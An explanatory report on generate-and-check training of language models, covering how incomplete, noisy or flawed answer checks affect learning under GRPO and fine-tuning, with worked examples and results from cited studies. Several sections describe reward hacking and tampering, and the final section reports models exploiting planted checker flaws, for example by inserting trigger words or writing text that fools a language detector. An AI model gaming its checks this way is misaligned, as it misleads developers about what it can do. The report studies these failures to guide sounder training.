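# Passing the check versus being right: surface constraints and accuracy in generate-and-check training of language models

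## How generate-and-check training works and what a passed check shows

Generate-and-check training is a family of methods for improving a language model with answers that the model writes itself. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities that its parameters determine. During training, the model writes several answers to a question, an automatic check accepts or rejects each one, and an update changes the parameters to make answers like the accepted ones more likely. Developers use these methods mostly for mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, where a short program can check the answers and nobody has to write solutions by hand.

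Most of the literature calls the automatic procedure a verifier, but this report uses the plainer word "check". A check usually tests something narrower than whether the answer is right. It may compare the final number with an answer key and ignore the working, or run a program on three of the millions of inputs it might receive. The pass rate is the share of the model's answers that the check accepts, and the accuracy is the share that are actually correct. Training aims to raise the pass rate, and whether accuracy rises too depends on what the check leaves untested.

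### The loop

One round has four steps:

1. Take a question from the training set and have the model answer it several times. The answers differ because the model draws its tokens at random.
2. Run the check on every answer and record a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. Change the parameters so that accepted answers become more probable.
4. Return to the first step with the changed model.

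Because of the fourth step, the next batch of training material comes from a model already trained using the check. A wrong answer that passes in the first round will tend to turn up more often in the second, and the same check will pass it again.

Generate-and-check training produces too many answers for people to read as it runs. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

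### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

The simplest way to carry out the third step is to fine-tune the model on the accepted answers, which means continuing its training on them so that it learns to imitate them.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early version of generate-and-check training. They showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write a rationale (a short piece of reasoning) and an answer for each training question. They kept only the rationales whose answers matched the answer key, fine-tuned the model on them, and had the improved model write a new set. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting, and the rounds continued until performance levelled off. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, accuracy rose from 36.6% with the worked examples alone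 to 68.8%.

The method learns nothing from a question that the model always gets wrong. The gradient, which gives the direction of the parameter change, makes this visible:

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | x) ]

Here x is the question, r̂ and ŷ are the model's rationale and answer, and y is the answer in the key. The term 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise, so rejected answers drop out of the sum. To make use of the questions the model got wrong, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the right answer as a hint, asked for a rationale leading to that answer, and trained on the rationale as if there had been no hint. Accuracy rose to 72.5%.

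Results also depend on when the answers are collected. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, compared collecting all the answers once, from the starting model, with collecting them continually as the model changed. Both versions kept only answers with a correct final result. They performed about equally well at first, but the continual version later did clearly better. Continual sampling keeps the training data closer to what the model currently produces, which should help when the check accepts the right things and could do harm when it does not.

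### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on the rewards its answers receive, and it can use failures as well as passes. The name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Developers had commonly scored answers with a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. Tulu 3 replaces the reward model with a fixed function that gives an answer 10 points if it passes the check and 0 if it fails.

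The training set held about 30,000 questions. Half were mathematics problems, for which the function extracted the final answer and compared it with the key. The other half were writing instructions with an explicit requirement, such as a minimum number of words, and each type of requirement had its own test. The paper describes the reward in both halves as a reward for correctness, but for the writing instructions, a bad text can earn it by meeting the requirement.

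Tulu 3 used an algorithm called PPO, which trains a second large network to estimate how much reward to expect. DeepSeekMath introduced a cheaper one, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which drops the second network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

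where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that answer, a negative one lowers it, and the size sets how hard the update pushes. GRPO's full objective also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalises drift away from a reference copy. Neither of these extra terms depends on whether the answer is right.

When rewards are only 1 or 0, the formula simplifies. If a share p of the group passes, each passing answer gets √((1−p)/p) and each failing answer gets −√(p/(1−p)). If one answer in eight passes, it gets +2.65; if seven pass, each of them gets +0.38. GRPO therefore reinforces a passing answer most when passes are rare. This is sensible on a difficult question, but GRPO reinforces a wrong answer just as strongly if it is the rare one that passes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies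 of faulty checks, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the check accepts.

Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by GRPO with rewards of this kind. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a marked place, and a program compared it with a reference answer. For programming, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the code. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that enclosed their reasoning in the prescribed tags. Guo and colleagues placed no constraint on the reasoning itself, and they left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. They also avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen that such models invite reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task.

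Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training with a narrow check can therefore produce a large and real gain. It probably helped that AIME answers are hard to guess. Each is a whole number from 0 to 999, while a blind guess on CommonsenseQA is right one time in five.

The finished DeepSeek-R1 was trained with both forms of the loop. After a first stage of GRPO, the developers sampled candidate answers, kept the best and fine-tuned on them together with other material. The combined set had about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The developers then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning.

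### Meeting a constraint, being right, and reasoning soundly

A surface constraint is a property of an answer that a program can test without checking whether the answer is right, such as its length, its format or its agreement with a few given examples. DeepSeek's reward for using the tags depends only on a surface constraint, so an answer can receive it even if the number between the tags is wrong.

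A response that passes the check may still be wrong, or may reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues openly based their filter on the assumption that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to incorrect ones. On average this seems to hold. They took questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training and showed the two rationales for each to 20 crowdworkers, who were 30% more likely to rank the later one higher. The test was small, but the reasoning improved even though the filter checked only the answers.

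In the same experiments, some accepted rationales were circular. They said that the answer must have a certain property and that one option had it, so that option was the answer, but they gave no argument that the option had the property. Simple cues such as similarity of meaning between question and option can bring accuracy on CommonsenseQA to about 30% without any reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling with more randomness to collect more accepted answers per question. This also let in more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse. On addition problems, where the model writes out its working digit by digit, the working became meaningless and learning stalled. This happened because the answer key, although correct, did not cover the working.

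What counts as a mistake by the check depends on what its designers want it to establish. A false positive is an incorrect answer that the check accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. If the goal is a correct final answer, accepting a lucky guess is not a mistake. But Gupta and Joshi point out that if the goal is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive.

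Finding either kind of mistake requires a trusted grader, one more reliable than the check. Many papers call this an oracle. It might be a complete answer key, a much larger set of program tests or a human expert. Trusted graders are often too slow or expensive to use at every training step, and for some tasks none exists. Researchers therefore tend to keep them outside the training loop and use them to measure what the check misses.

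### What follows from a pass and from a failure

A condition is necessary for correctness if every correct answer meets it, and sufficient if every answer that meets it is correct. Most checks test necessary conditions, because those are easy to write down. For example, a correct program must give the right output on the examples in the problem statement, and a correct timetable must not put one teacher in two rooms at once.

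If a correct answer must meet the tested condition, any answer that fails the check is wrong. An answer that passes may still be wrong, because incorrect answers can meet the condition too. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls answers that pass "non-falsified", meaning that the check did not find the faults it looked for. The standard training loop treats a reward of 1 as just as reliable as a reward of 0 when it makes passing answers more likely and failing answers less likely.

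A failed check proves that an answer is wrong only if the check tests for something a correct answer must have, and designers can be wrong about what that is. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a check that compares strings of characters and rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". This failure proves only that the strings differ. A language model used to look for errors may also reject valid solutions, and Xu and colleagues say that one has to measure how often this happens instead of assuming it doesn't.

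Checks that are sufficient to establish correctness are rarer. A formal proof checker such as Lean comes close because it certifies that a proof establishes its formal statement. But as Gupta and Joshi note, it does not check whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

### A worked example: four people in four houses

Four houses stand in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. Ada, Bram, Cleo and Dov each live in a different house. Cleo lives in house 4, Bram lives immediately to the right of Ada, and Dov does not live in house 1. The only arrangement that fits is Ada in 1, Bram in 2, Dov in 3 and Cleo in 4.

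The check tests only whether the answer uses each house once, without using the clues. Of the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 arrangements that would pass, 23 are wrong. Xu and colleagues used a similar check to train models on ZebraLogic, a collection of house puzzles. It tests the answer's layout and whether its values are permitted, without using the clues or the solution. Before training, roughly three quarters of the answers that passed were wrong.

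Now let the model answer the puzzle eight times, with this outcome:

| Answer | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Wrong, but uses each house once | 4 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Wrong, puts two people in one house | 3 | 0 | −1.29 |

The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or 0.484. A passing answer gets (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or about +0.77, and a failing answer gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484, or about −1.29. GRPO gives the same +0.77 to the right answer and to each of the four wrong answers that pass, so four fifths of the upward push goes to errors. If those four answers are all the same arrangement, that arrangement gets four times the upward push of the right one.

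The check rejects 3 of the 7 wrong answers, and a pass raises the chance that an answer is right from 1 in 8 to 1 in 5. Two error rates are easy to confuse here. The check accepts 4 of the 7 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 57%, while 4 of the 5 accepted answers are wrong, which is 80%. The false positive rate is used to calculate Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a check separates right answers from wrong ones. The 80% figure is closer to what the model learns from, because it describes the mix of answers that training reinforces.

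If a model fine-tuned on the five accepted answers reproduces their proportions exactly, the three answers with a doubled-up house disappear. The pass rate rises from 62.5% to 100%, while accuracy rises from 12.5% to only 20%. A developer who watches only the pass rate will think the model has solved the puzzle.

Once every answer passes, the check gives no further signal. The accepted answers are whatever the model already writes, so on average another round of fine-tuning changes nothing. GRPO would also stall, because every reward and the mean reward equal 1, which makes every advantage zero. This is the simplest form of entrenchment, the state in which a wrong answer has become so common that the loop no longer supplies a signal to remove it.

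The proportions still change by chance. At 20% accuracy, a new set of eight answers has a 0.8⁸, or about 17%, chance of containing no right answer. Under the same assumption, the model then never produces the right arrangement again. After enough rounds, the model is either always right or always wrong on this puzzle, with only a 20% chance of being always right.

Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common in ordinary training. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of questions with all answers accepted kept rising during training. The developers therefore sampled extra questions and discarded every group in which all answers passed or all failed. Adding this step to an otherwise complete system raised its AIME score from 42 to 50. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), which trained a model to use tools for mathematics, applied the same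 rule and discarded 60.7% of its groups.

Both projects compared final answers with a reference. When every answer in a group passed, the model could therefore usually already answer the question, and discarding the group did little harm. But the rule uses only rewards, so with the four-house check in place it would also discard the entrenched puzzle, as if the model had nothing left to learn from it.

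If a trusted grader had replaced the check, the right answer among the original eight would have earned an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38. Even after entrenchment, a trusted grader could restart learning as long as a right answer still turned up now and then. The timing of the switch matters because once the right arrangement has vanished, all eight answers fail, every advantage is again zero, and even a trusted grader can't restart learning.

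The 20% is not a forecast for any real model. A model uses the same parameters for all its questions, so training on other puzzles with stricter checks might lead it to read the clues in this one too, but it might equally learn to ignore them. Fine-tuning also does not reproduce proportions exactly, and GRPO removes failing answers over many small updates, during which the balance among passing answers can shift.

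### The boundary with tampering

In the four-house example, the check runs exactly as designed and still accepts wrong answers. Tampering is a different failure, in which the model alters the check or its surroundings, for instance by overwriting the file of tests that will grade its program. Gupta and Joshi identify four places where errors enter the loop, of which only the last is tampering: the reference answers, the step that extracts and compares the model's answer, the check itself, and any access that lets the model change the check.

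Writers often use "reward hacking" both for tampering with a check and for passing an incomplete check with a wrong answer, but the two need different fixes. A developer can stop tampering by removing the model's access to the grading files. That would not change any reward in the four-house table, because the model never touched the check. There the developer has to test more of what the puzzle asks, or stop treating a pass as proof that the answer is right.

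## Code training with a check that errs at random

The check in the four-house puzzle makes the same mistakes in every round, so an arrangement that passes once will always pass. Other checks err at random, so the same wrong answer may pass once and fail the next time. Researchers call these errors noise. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked how much noise GRPO can withstand, and whether noise only slows learning or also changes its final result.

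Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python programming problems. A set of public and hidden tests served as the trusted grader, although they acknowledge that these tests may miss some faults. They flipped some of the grader's verdicts at random before passing them to GRPO, with one probability for right programs and another for wrong ones. GRPO sampled eight programs per problem, and each run lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the training set. They ran every setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems using the unflipped verdicts.

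### Youden's index and the three outcomes

Rad and colleagues describe the quality of a check by Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of right answers that the check accepts. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect check has J = 1. A check with J = 0 accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdict carries no information, and a check with a negative J accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. J also equals 1 − FPR − FNR, where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of right answers that the check rejects.

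The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. Training changed that as follows:

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose whenever J was positive, hardly moved at zero and collapsed below zero.

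### The equation of motion

To explain this pattern, Rad and colleagues consider a single problem with answers that are either right or wrong. Let p be the probability that the model answers wrongly. Training changes p through an underlying score z, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Each sampled answer moves z by its advantage times a sensitivity, which is (1 − p) for a wrong answer and −p for a right one. Wrong answers turn up with probability p and right ones with probability 1 − p. If their average advantages are A_wrong and A_right, the average push on z is

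p(1 − p) · A_wrong − (1 − p)p · A_right = −p(1 − p)(A_right − A_wrong)

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the same factor enters a second time.

That leaves the gap between the two advantages. A right answer earns an average reward of TPR and a wrong one an average reward of FPR. GRPO subtracts the same mean from both and divides both by the same standard deviation, so the gap is J/σ(p). Putting the pieces together gives

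dp/dt = −η (J/σ(p)) p²(1 − p)²

Here t is training time, η is the learning rate, and σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)) is the standard deviation of the rewards that GRPO receives, where q = TPR − Jp is the pass rate.

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J > 0, p falls towards 0 and the model ends up always right. If J = 0, p has no tendency to move. If J < 0, p rises towards 1. The paper's title refers to this result. As long as J is positive, random errors change how fast the model learns (its rate) but not where it ends up (its fate). The factor p²(1 − p)² makes learning slow on problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Learning stops at exactly p = 1, as it does in the four-house puzzle once the right arrangement has vanished.

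Suppose the model is wrong half the time, and the check accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Then J = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. The pass rate is q = 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55, which makes σ = √(0.55 × 0.45), or 0.497. With a perfect check σ would be 0.5. The speed is therefore η × (0.7/0.497) × 0.0625 = 0.088η, compared with 0.125η for the perfect check, or about 70%. (The paper prints the ratio of speeds as 1/J, which is really the ratio of training times.)

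The 70% figure holds only near the middle of the range of p. At p = 0.9 the same check gives 47% of the clean speed, and at p = 0.01 only 23%. Near the end of training, a perfect check accepts almost every answer, so the rewards vary little and GRPO magnifies the few differences that remain. A check that rejects a tenth of the right answers keeps the rewards more varied, so the updates stay small.

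### How well the runs match the equation

The runs confirm that the sign of J matters. They do not show that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy, because every run stopped after two passes, when the clean run was 2.2 points ahead of the run at J = 0.7. Rad and colleagues say they take no position on the final accuracy.

The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the equation predicts. At the start, when 87% of answers were wrong, a J of −0.1 should lower accuracy about a fifteenth as fast as a perfect check raises it. Instead, the model lost nearly all its accuracy in the time a perfect check took to add 8 points. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, more of its answers may have run past the length limit and received a reward of zero, which would have lowered J further.

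In the two runs at J = 0.3, accepting 70% of wrong programs did more harm than rejecting 70% of right ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula for the end of training, but under that formula errors die out faster when the check never rejects a right answer, which is the opposite of the result. The early phase of training explains the result better. At p = 0.87, the equation predicts that the run with wrong rejections learns 2.3 times as fast as the other, because its passes are rare and GRPO reinforces a rare pass strongly. Calculating the same averages for groups of eight reduces the advantage to about 1.25 times, still in the same direction as in the experiment.

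Rad and colleagues' claim about final accuracy depends on their having switched off GRPO's penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. In their analysis, when the penalty is on, p settles where the penalty balances the reward. A lower J weakens the reward's effect, so p settles closer to its reference value, and random errors lower the final accuracy however long training lasts.

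### The most common accepted answer wins

A programming problem usually has several right solutions. Rad and colleagues extend the analysis to this case by treating each recurring way of solving the problem as a separate answer. If yᵢ is the share of solution i among the right answers, then

dyᵢ/dt = κ yᵢ (yᵢ − Σ yⱼ²)

where κ is positive as long as J > 0. Take three right solutions with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sum of squares is 0.46, so only the first solution grows, and it grows until it has crowded out the other two. All three receive the same average advantage, but the model samples the common solution more often and so reinforces it more often. Among wrong answers the effect runs in reverse: the most common one shrinks fastest, and the wrong answers that remain tend towards equal shares.

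This derivation does not require the accepted answers to be right. If a check always accepts certain answers and always rejects the rest, the equations for a perfect check still apply, with "accepted" in place of "right" and "rejected" in place of "wrong". The accepted answer with the highest starting probability should therefore come to dominate, even if it is wrong. This is an inference from the equations, and Rad and colleagues did not test it.

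The four-house puzzle shows how much this could matter. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 1/8 for the right arrangement, 4/8 for a single wrong arrangement that passes the check, and 1/8 for each of three arrangements that fail. According to the equations, the right arrangement becomes less likely from the first step, even though the check always accepts it. By the time the failing arrangements make up only 1% of answers, the right one has fallen from 12.5% to about 1.4%. Imitating the accepted answers in proportion to their probabilities would have raised it to 20%.

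In this example, the check's J, measured against correctness, starts at 1 − 4/7, or 0.43. The errors belong to particular answers, so the false positive rate rises as the failing arrangements disappear, and J falls towards zero. If the errors were random, the same starting J would lead to steady improvement. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, but then a positive J at the start does not guarantee the outcome. The calculation assumes large groups and a separate score for each arrangement. A real model shares its parameters among many puzzles, which could speed up the takeover or prevent it.

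### Random flips in other experiments

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO. For some questions, they flipped the reward of every answer. With 40% of questions flipped, J is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. With 50% flipped, J is 0, and training failed.

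The signs agree with the equation, but the noisy run did better than a fivefold slowdown would suggest. A second experiment by Lv and colleagues explains much of this. They rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking the answer, and accuracy peaked at 70.2% before falling, as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. Most of the climb from 5% therefore needed no information about correctness. Above 70.2%, clean rewards added 5.6 points and rewards with 40% flipped added 1.8, so training tolerated the noise much less well than the full climb suggests.

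Meta's Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly in the same study. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, where J = 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning. The equation represents ability only through p and describes only average updates. A model that is seldom right produces few right answers for the check to reward, so the scatter from random flips may overwhelm a small average push in the right direction.

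Results at J = 0 also depend on the model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that Qwen2.5-Math models could gain a lot from random rewards, while Llama and OLMo models often did not. Gupta and Joshi give the MATH-500 gain from random rewards as 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. With spurious rewards, the share of Qwen answers that used code in their reasoning also rose from 65% to over 90%. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One proposal is that GRPO's limit on the size of an update favours habits the model already has, and another is that stronger models gain more. A third is that the model had already seen the test problems, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text. If it had seen them, a Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence that it learned anything from the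 check.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection, with three tests per problem and a reward equal to the share of tests passed. In their main series, they inverted all the test results for a whole group of answers at once. The average validation score stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 0.890 for flip rates up to 20%, was about 2 points below it at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. These figures are imprecise because there were only 90 validation problems. At a 20% flip rate, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

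Whole-group flips are a mild form of noise. Inverting every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A, so at a flip rate f the average advantage is (1 − f)A − fA = (1 − 2f)A, which has the right sign for any f below one half. The factor 1 − 2f is J again. Flipping answers one at a time scrambles the ranking within the group. Plesner and colleagues found that such flips lowered scores more than whole-group flips did, although Lv and colleagues had argued that they would barely affect the final result. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 with whole-group flips, 0.864 with flips of single programs and 0.854 with flips of single test results, compared with 0.900 for clean training. The scores for single programs and single test results rest on two runs each.

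Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether a program would pass them. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best true score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704, then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passes, but the smaller judge's acceptances were less often correct. Each figure comes from a single run. A judge's mistakes depend on the program it is judging, so they are not random as the flips were, which Plesner and colleagues redrew every time a problem came up.

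### Labels taken from the model's own mistakes

Unlike a random flip, a wrong entry in an answer key stays the same on every pass through the data. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied wrong entries that came from the model being trained, starting with a dataset in which Shao and colleagues had used Qwen2.5-Math-7B's wrong answers as the key. Using stronger models and manual inspection, Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of these supposedly wrong entries were right. Earlier claims that models learn well from entirely wrong labels therefore relied on partly correct data.

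They removed those entries, which left 12,769 problems, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. With every label wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9.0 points lower than with correct labels, and no better than when the reward only required an answer in the right format. The average drop in accuracy across their benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%, and they found no rate low enough to be harmless.

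The equation describes one question at a time, which helps to explain why wrong entries in the answer key have a different effect from random flips. If 10% of verdicts are flipped at random, J is 0.8 on every question. If 10% of the key's entries are wrong instead, J is 1 on nine questions out of ten. On the tenth, the check rejects every right answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches the key, so J is −0.3 if 30% of the model's wrong answers match. The average over all ten questions is 0.87, higher than with random flips, yet on the tenth question every pass through the data strengthens the same mistake. The 150 steps that Lv and colleagues plotted left little opportunity for such repetition, even by chance, since each step used at most 128 questions from a set of 57,000.

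Where the label comes from also matters. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that a label influences this kind of training only to the extent that the model can produce answers that match it. A wrong label copied from the model's own mistakes meets that condition from the start. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the average reward was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, because the model could reproduce its old errors more easily than it could produce the right answers. The model's choices also narrowed faster. Zhu and Kang call this form of entrenchment a confirmation bias loop.

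Some of the damage shows up only when the model gets several attempts at a question. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The model trained on wrong labels scored higher than the untrained model at k = 1 but up to 6.1 points lower at larger k. It had probably learned the expected format, which carries over to new questions, but lost some of the variety in its answers that had occasionally produced a correct one.

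Training on labels that the model rarely matches can also lower accuracy. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as the answer key, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. With such a key, right answers almost never pass and wrong ones pass only by rare coincidence, so J is close to zero or slightly negative. GRPO reinforces a pass most strongly when passes are rare.

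Zhu and Kang found similar losses from ordinary human errors. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the verdicts "good enough" and "destructive" by applying the first to random flips and the second to wrong labels that follow the model's own errors.

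### Correcting the update for a known error rate

If a check errs at random and its error rates are known, the training algorithm can compensate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways of doing so. The backward correction changes the reward so that its average equals the true one. The average recorded reward is FPR for a wrong answer and FPR + J for a right one, so the corrected reward is

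r′ = (r − FPR)/J

With the error rates from the worked example, the corrected reward is 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 for a pass and −0.2/0.7 = −0.29 for a failure. A right answer passes nine times in ten, so its reward averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, while a wrong answer's averages 0. When J is small, dividing by it produces large positive and negative rewards that cancel only over many samples. The correction must come after GRPO has standardised the rewards, because standardising would cancel the correction's subtraction and division.

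The forward correction reweights the updates and needs only the rate of wrong rejections (FNR). It can use a weight of FNR for a pass and FNR − 1 for a failure, or +0.1 and −0.9 in the example. Right answers then average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and wrong answers average 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7, which is −J. The average update therefore points in the same direction as with an error-free check, but is smaller. To estimate FNR during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers.

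El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, likewise estimate how often rewards flip and remove the resulting bias from the update. Gupta and Joshi compile the gains from such corrections. When Cai and colleagues made the check reject right answers because of their format, training with the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real checks, their corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics, using a set of labelled examples to estimate the flip rates. Uncorrected random flips had lowered their models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. That setup kept the penalty for drifting from the reference model but left out the usual limit on update size. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points, so the setup caused part of the loss.

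Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction on data with half the labels wrong and supplied the true error rates. Neither it nor four other modified algorithms, including DAPO, consistently improved on plain GRPO, and all five stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points behind plain GRPO on clean data. The forward correction falls short because it uses an average error rate, which doesn't identify the questions with wrong labels. With half the labels wrong, FNR averages 0.5, so a pass gets +0.5 and a failure gets −0.5. On a question with a wrong label, the right answer still gets −0.5 every time, and the mistake that matches the label still gets +0.5.

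Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, note that limits on update size and penalties for drift can shrink a harmful update but cannot reverse it. Their method decides whether to apply each update, refer it to a second check or skip it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it applied about 41% of the proposed updates, and 7.0% of those pointed the wrong way. If the same number had been chosen at random, that share would have been 2.6 percentage points higher. The method avoids some of the damage but discards more than half of the training signal. Zhu and Kang's remedy is to repair the labels, which works only where someone can find the errors. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either noise correction against errors tied to a feature of the answer that the model can learn to produce.

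## Arithmetic training with a flaw planted in the checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied checker errors that a model can exploit, unlike random flips, which a model cannot make more likely by changing how it writes an answer. They started from a check that was always right, planted a known flaw in it, and tracked the model's true accuracy alongside its reward.

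The questions were sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They came from *REASONING GYM* (2025), a library of programs that write problems and check the answers. A program can compute such a sum exactly and almost instantly, so Egashira and colleagues had a trusted grader, which they applied to every answer the models wrote in training. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the Allen Institute's OLMo3-7B, using GRPO with an adjustment from DAPO. Each of the 500 steps used 64 new questions with four answers each. They set the difficulty so that about 20% of answers were right at the start and about 90% after training with the correct check.

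### Random and systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, as with the random flips in code training. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on another feature of the question or answer, called the trigger, such as a particular word or a number close to the right one. By this definition, the wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang studied also cause systematic errors, with a different trigger for each question.

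Random error rates stay constant throughout training, but systematic error rates can change a great deal because the model can learn to produce or avoid whatever triggers the error. A check that accepts few wrong answers at the start may accept nearly all of them 50 steps later.

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes by comparing each run with one trained on the correct check. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it stops rising at a clearly lower level. In a collapse, it falls during training, often to near zero.

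### What each flaw did

After training, Egashira and colleagues tested the models on 500 new questions, with 16 answers to each:

| Flaw in the check | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
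| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects answers that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

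Random errors mostly delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues would predict from a positive Youden's index, but the models did not always catch up. OLMo finished 13.5 points behind when the check rejected half of its right answers. At the 50% error rate, wrong acceptances harmed Qwen more than wrong rejections did, as in the code experiments, but harmed OLMo less.

Systematic rejections also delayed learning. Models trained with the correct check often use the formula marker, a piece of LaTeX code that opens a displayed equation. When the check rejected right answers that contained the marker, the models stopped using it and then learned arithmetic as usual.

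In a more extreme test, the check rejected every right answer written in English. At first this meant nearly all right answers, but accuracy still rose after a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misclassify its text. Neither model tampered with the check, and both had to get the sum right to pass. Wrong rejections alone are fairly safe because every answer that the loop reinforces is still correct. But the model needs some way around the rejection. If a check rejected every answer to one type of question, the model would get no useful signal on that type.

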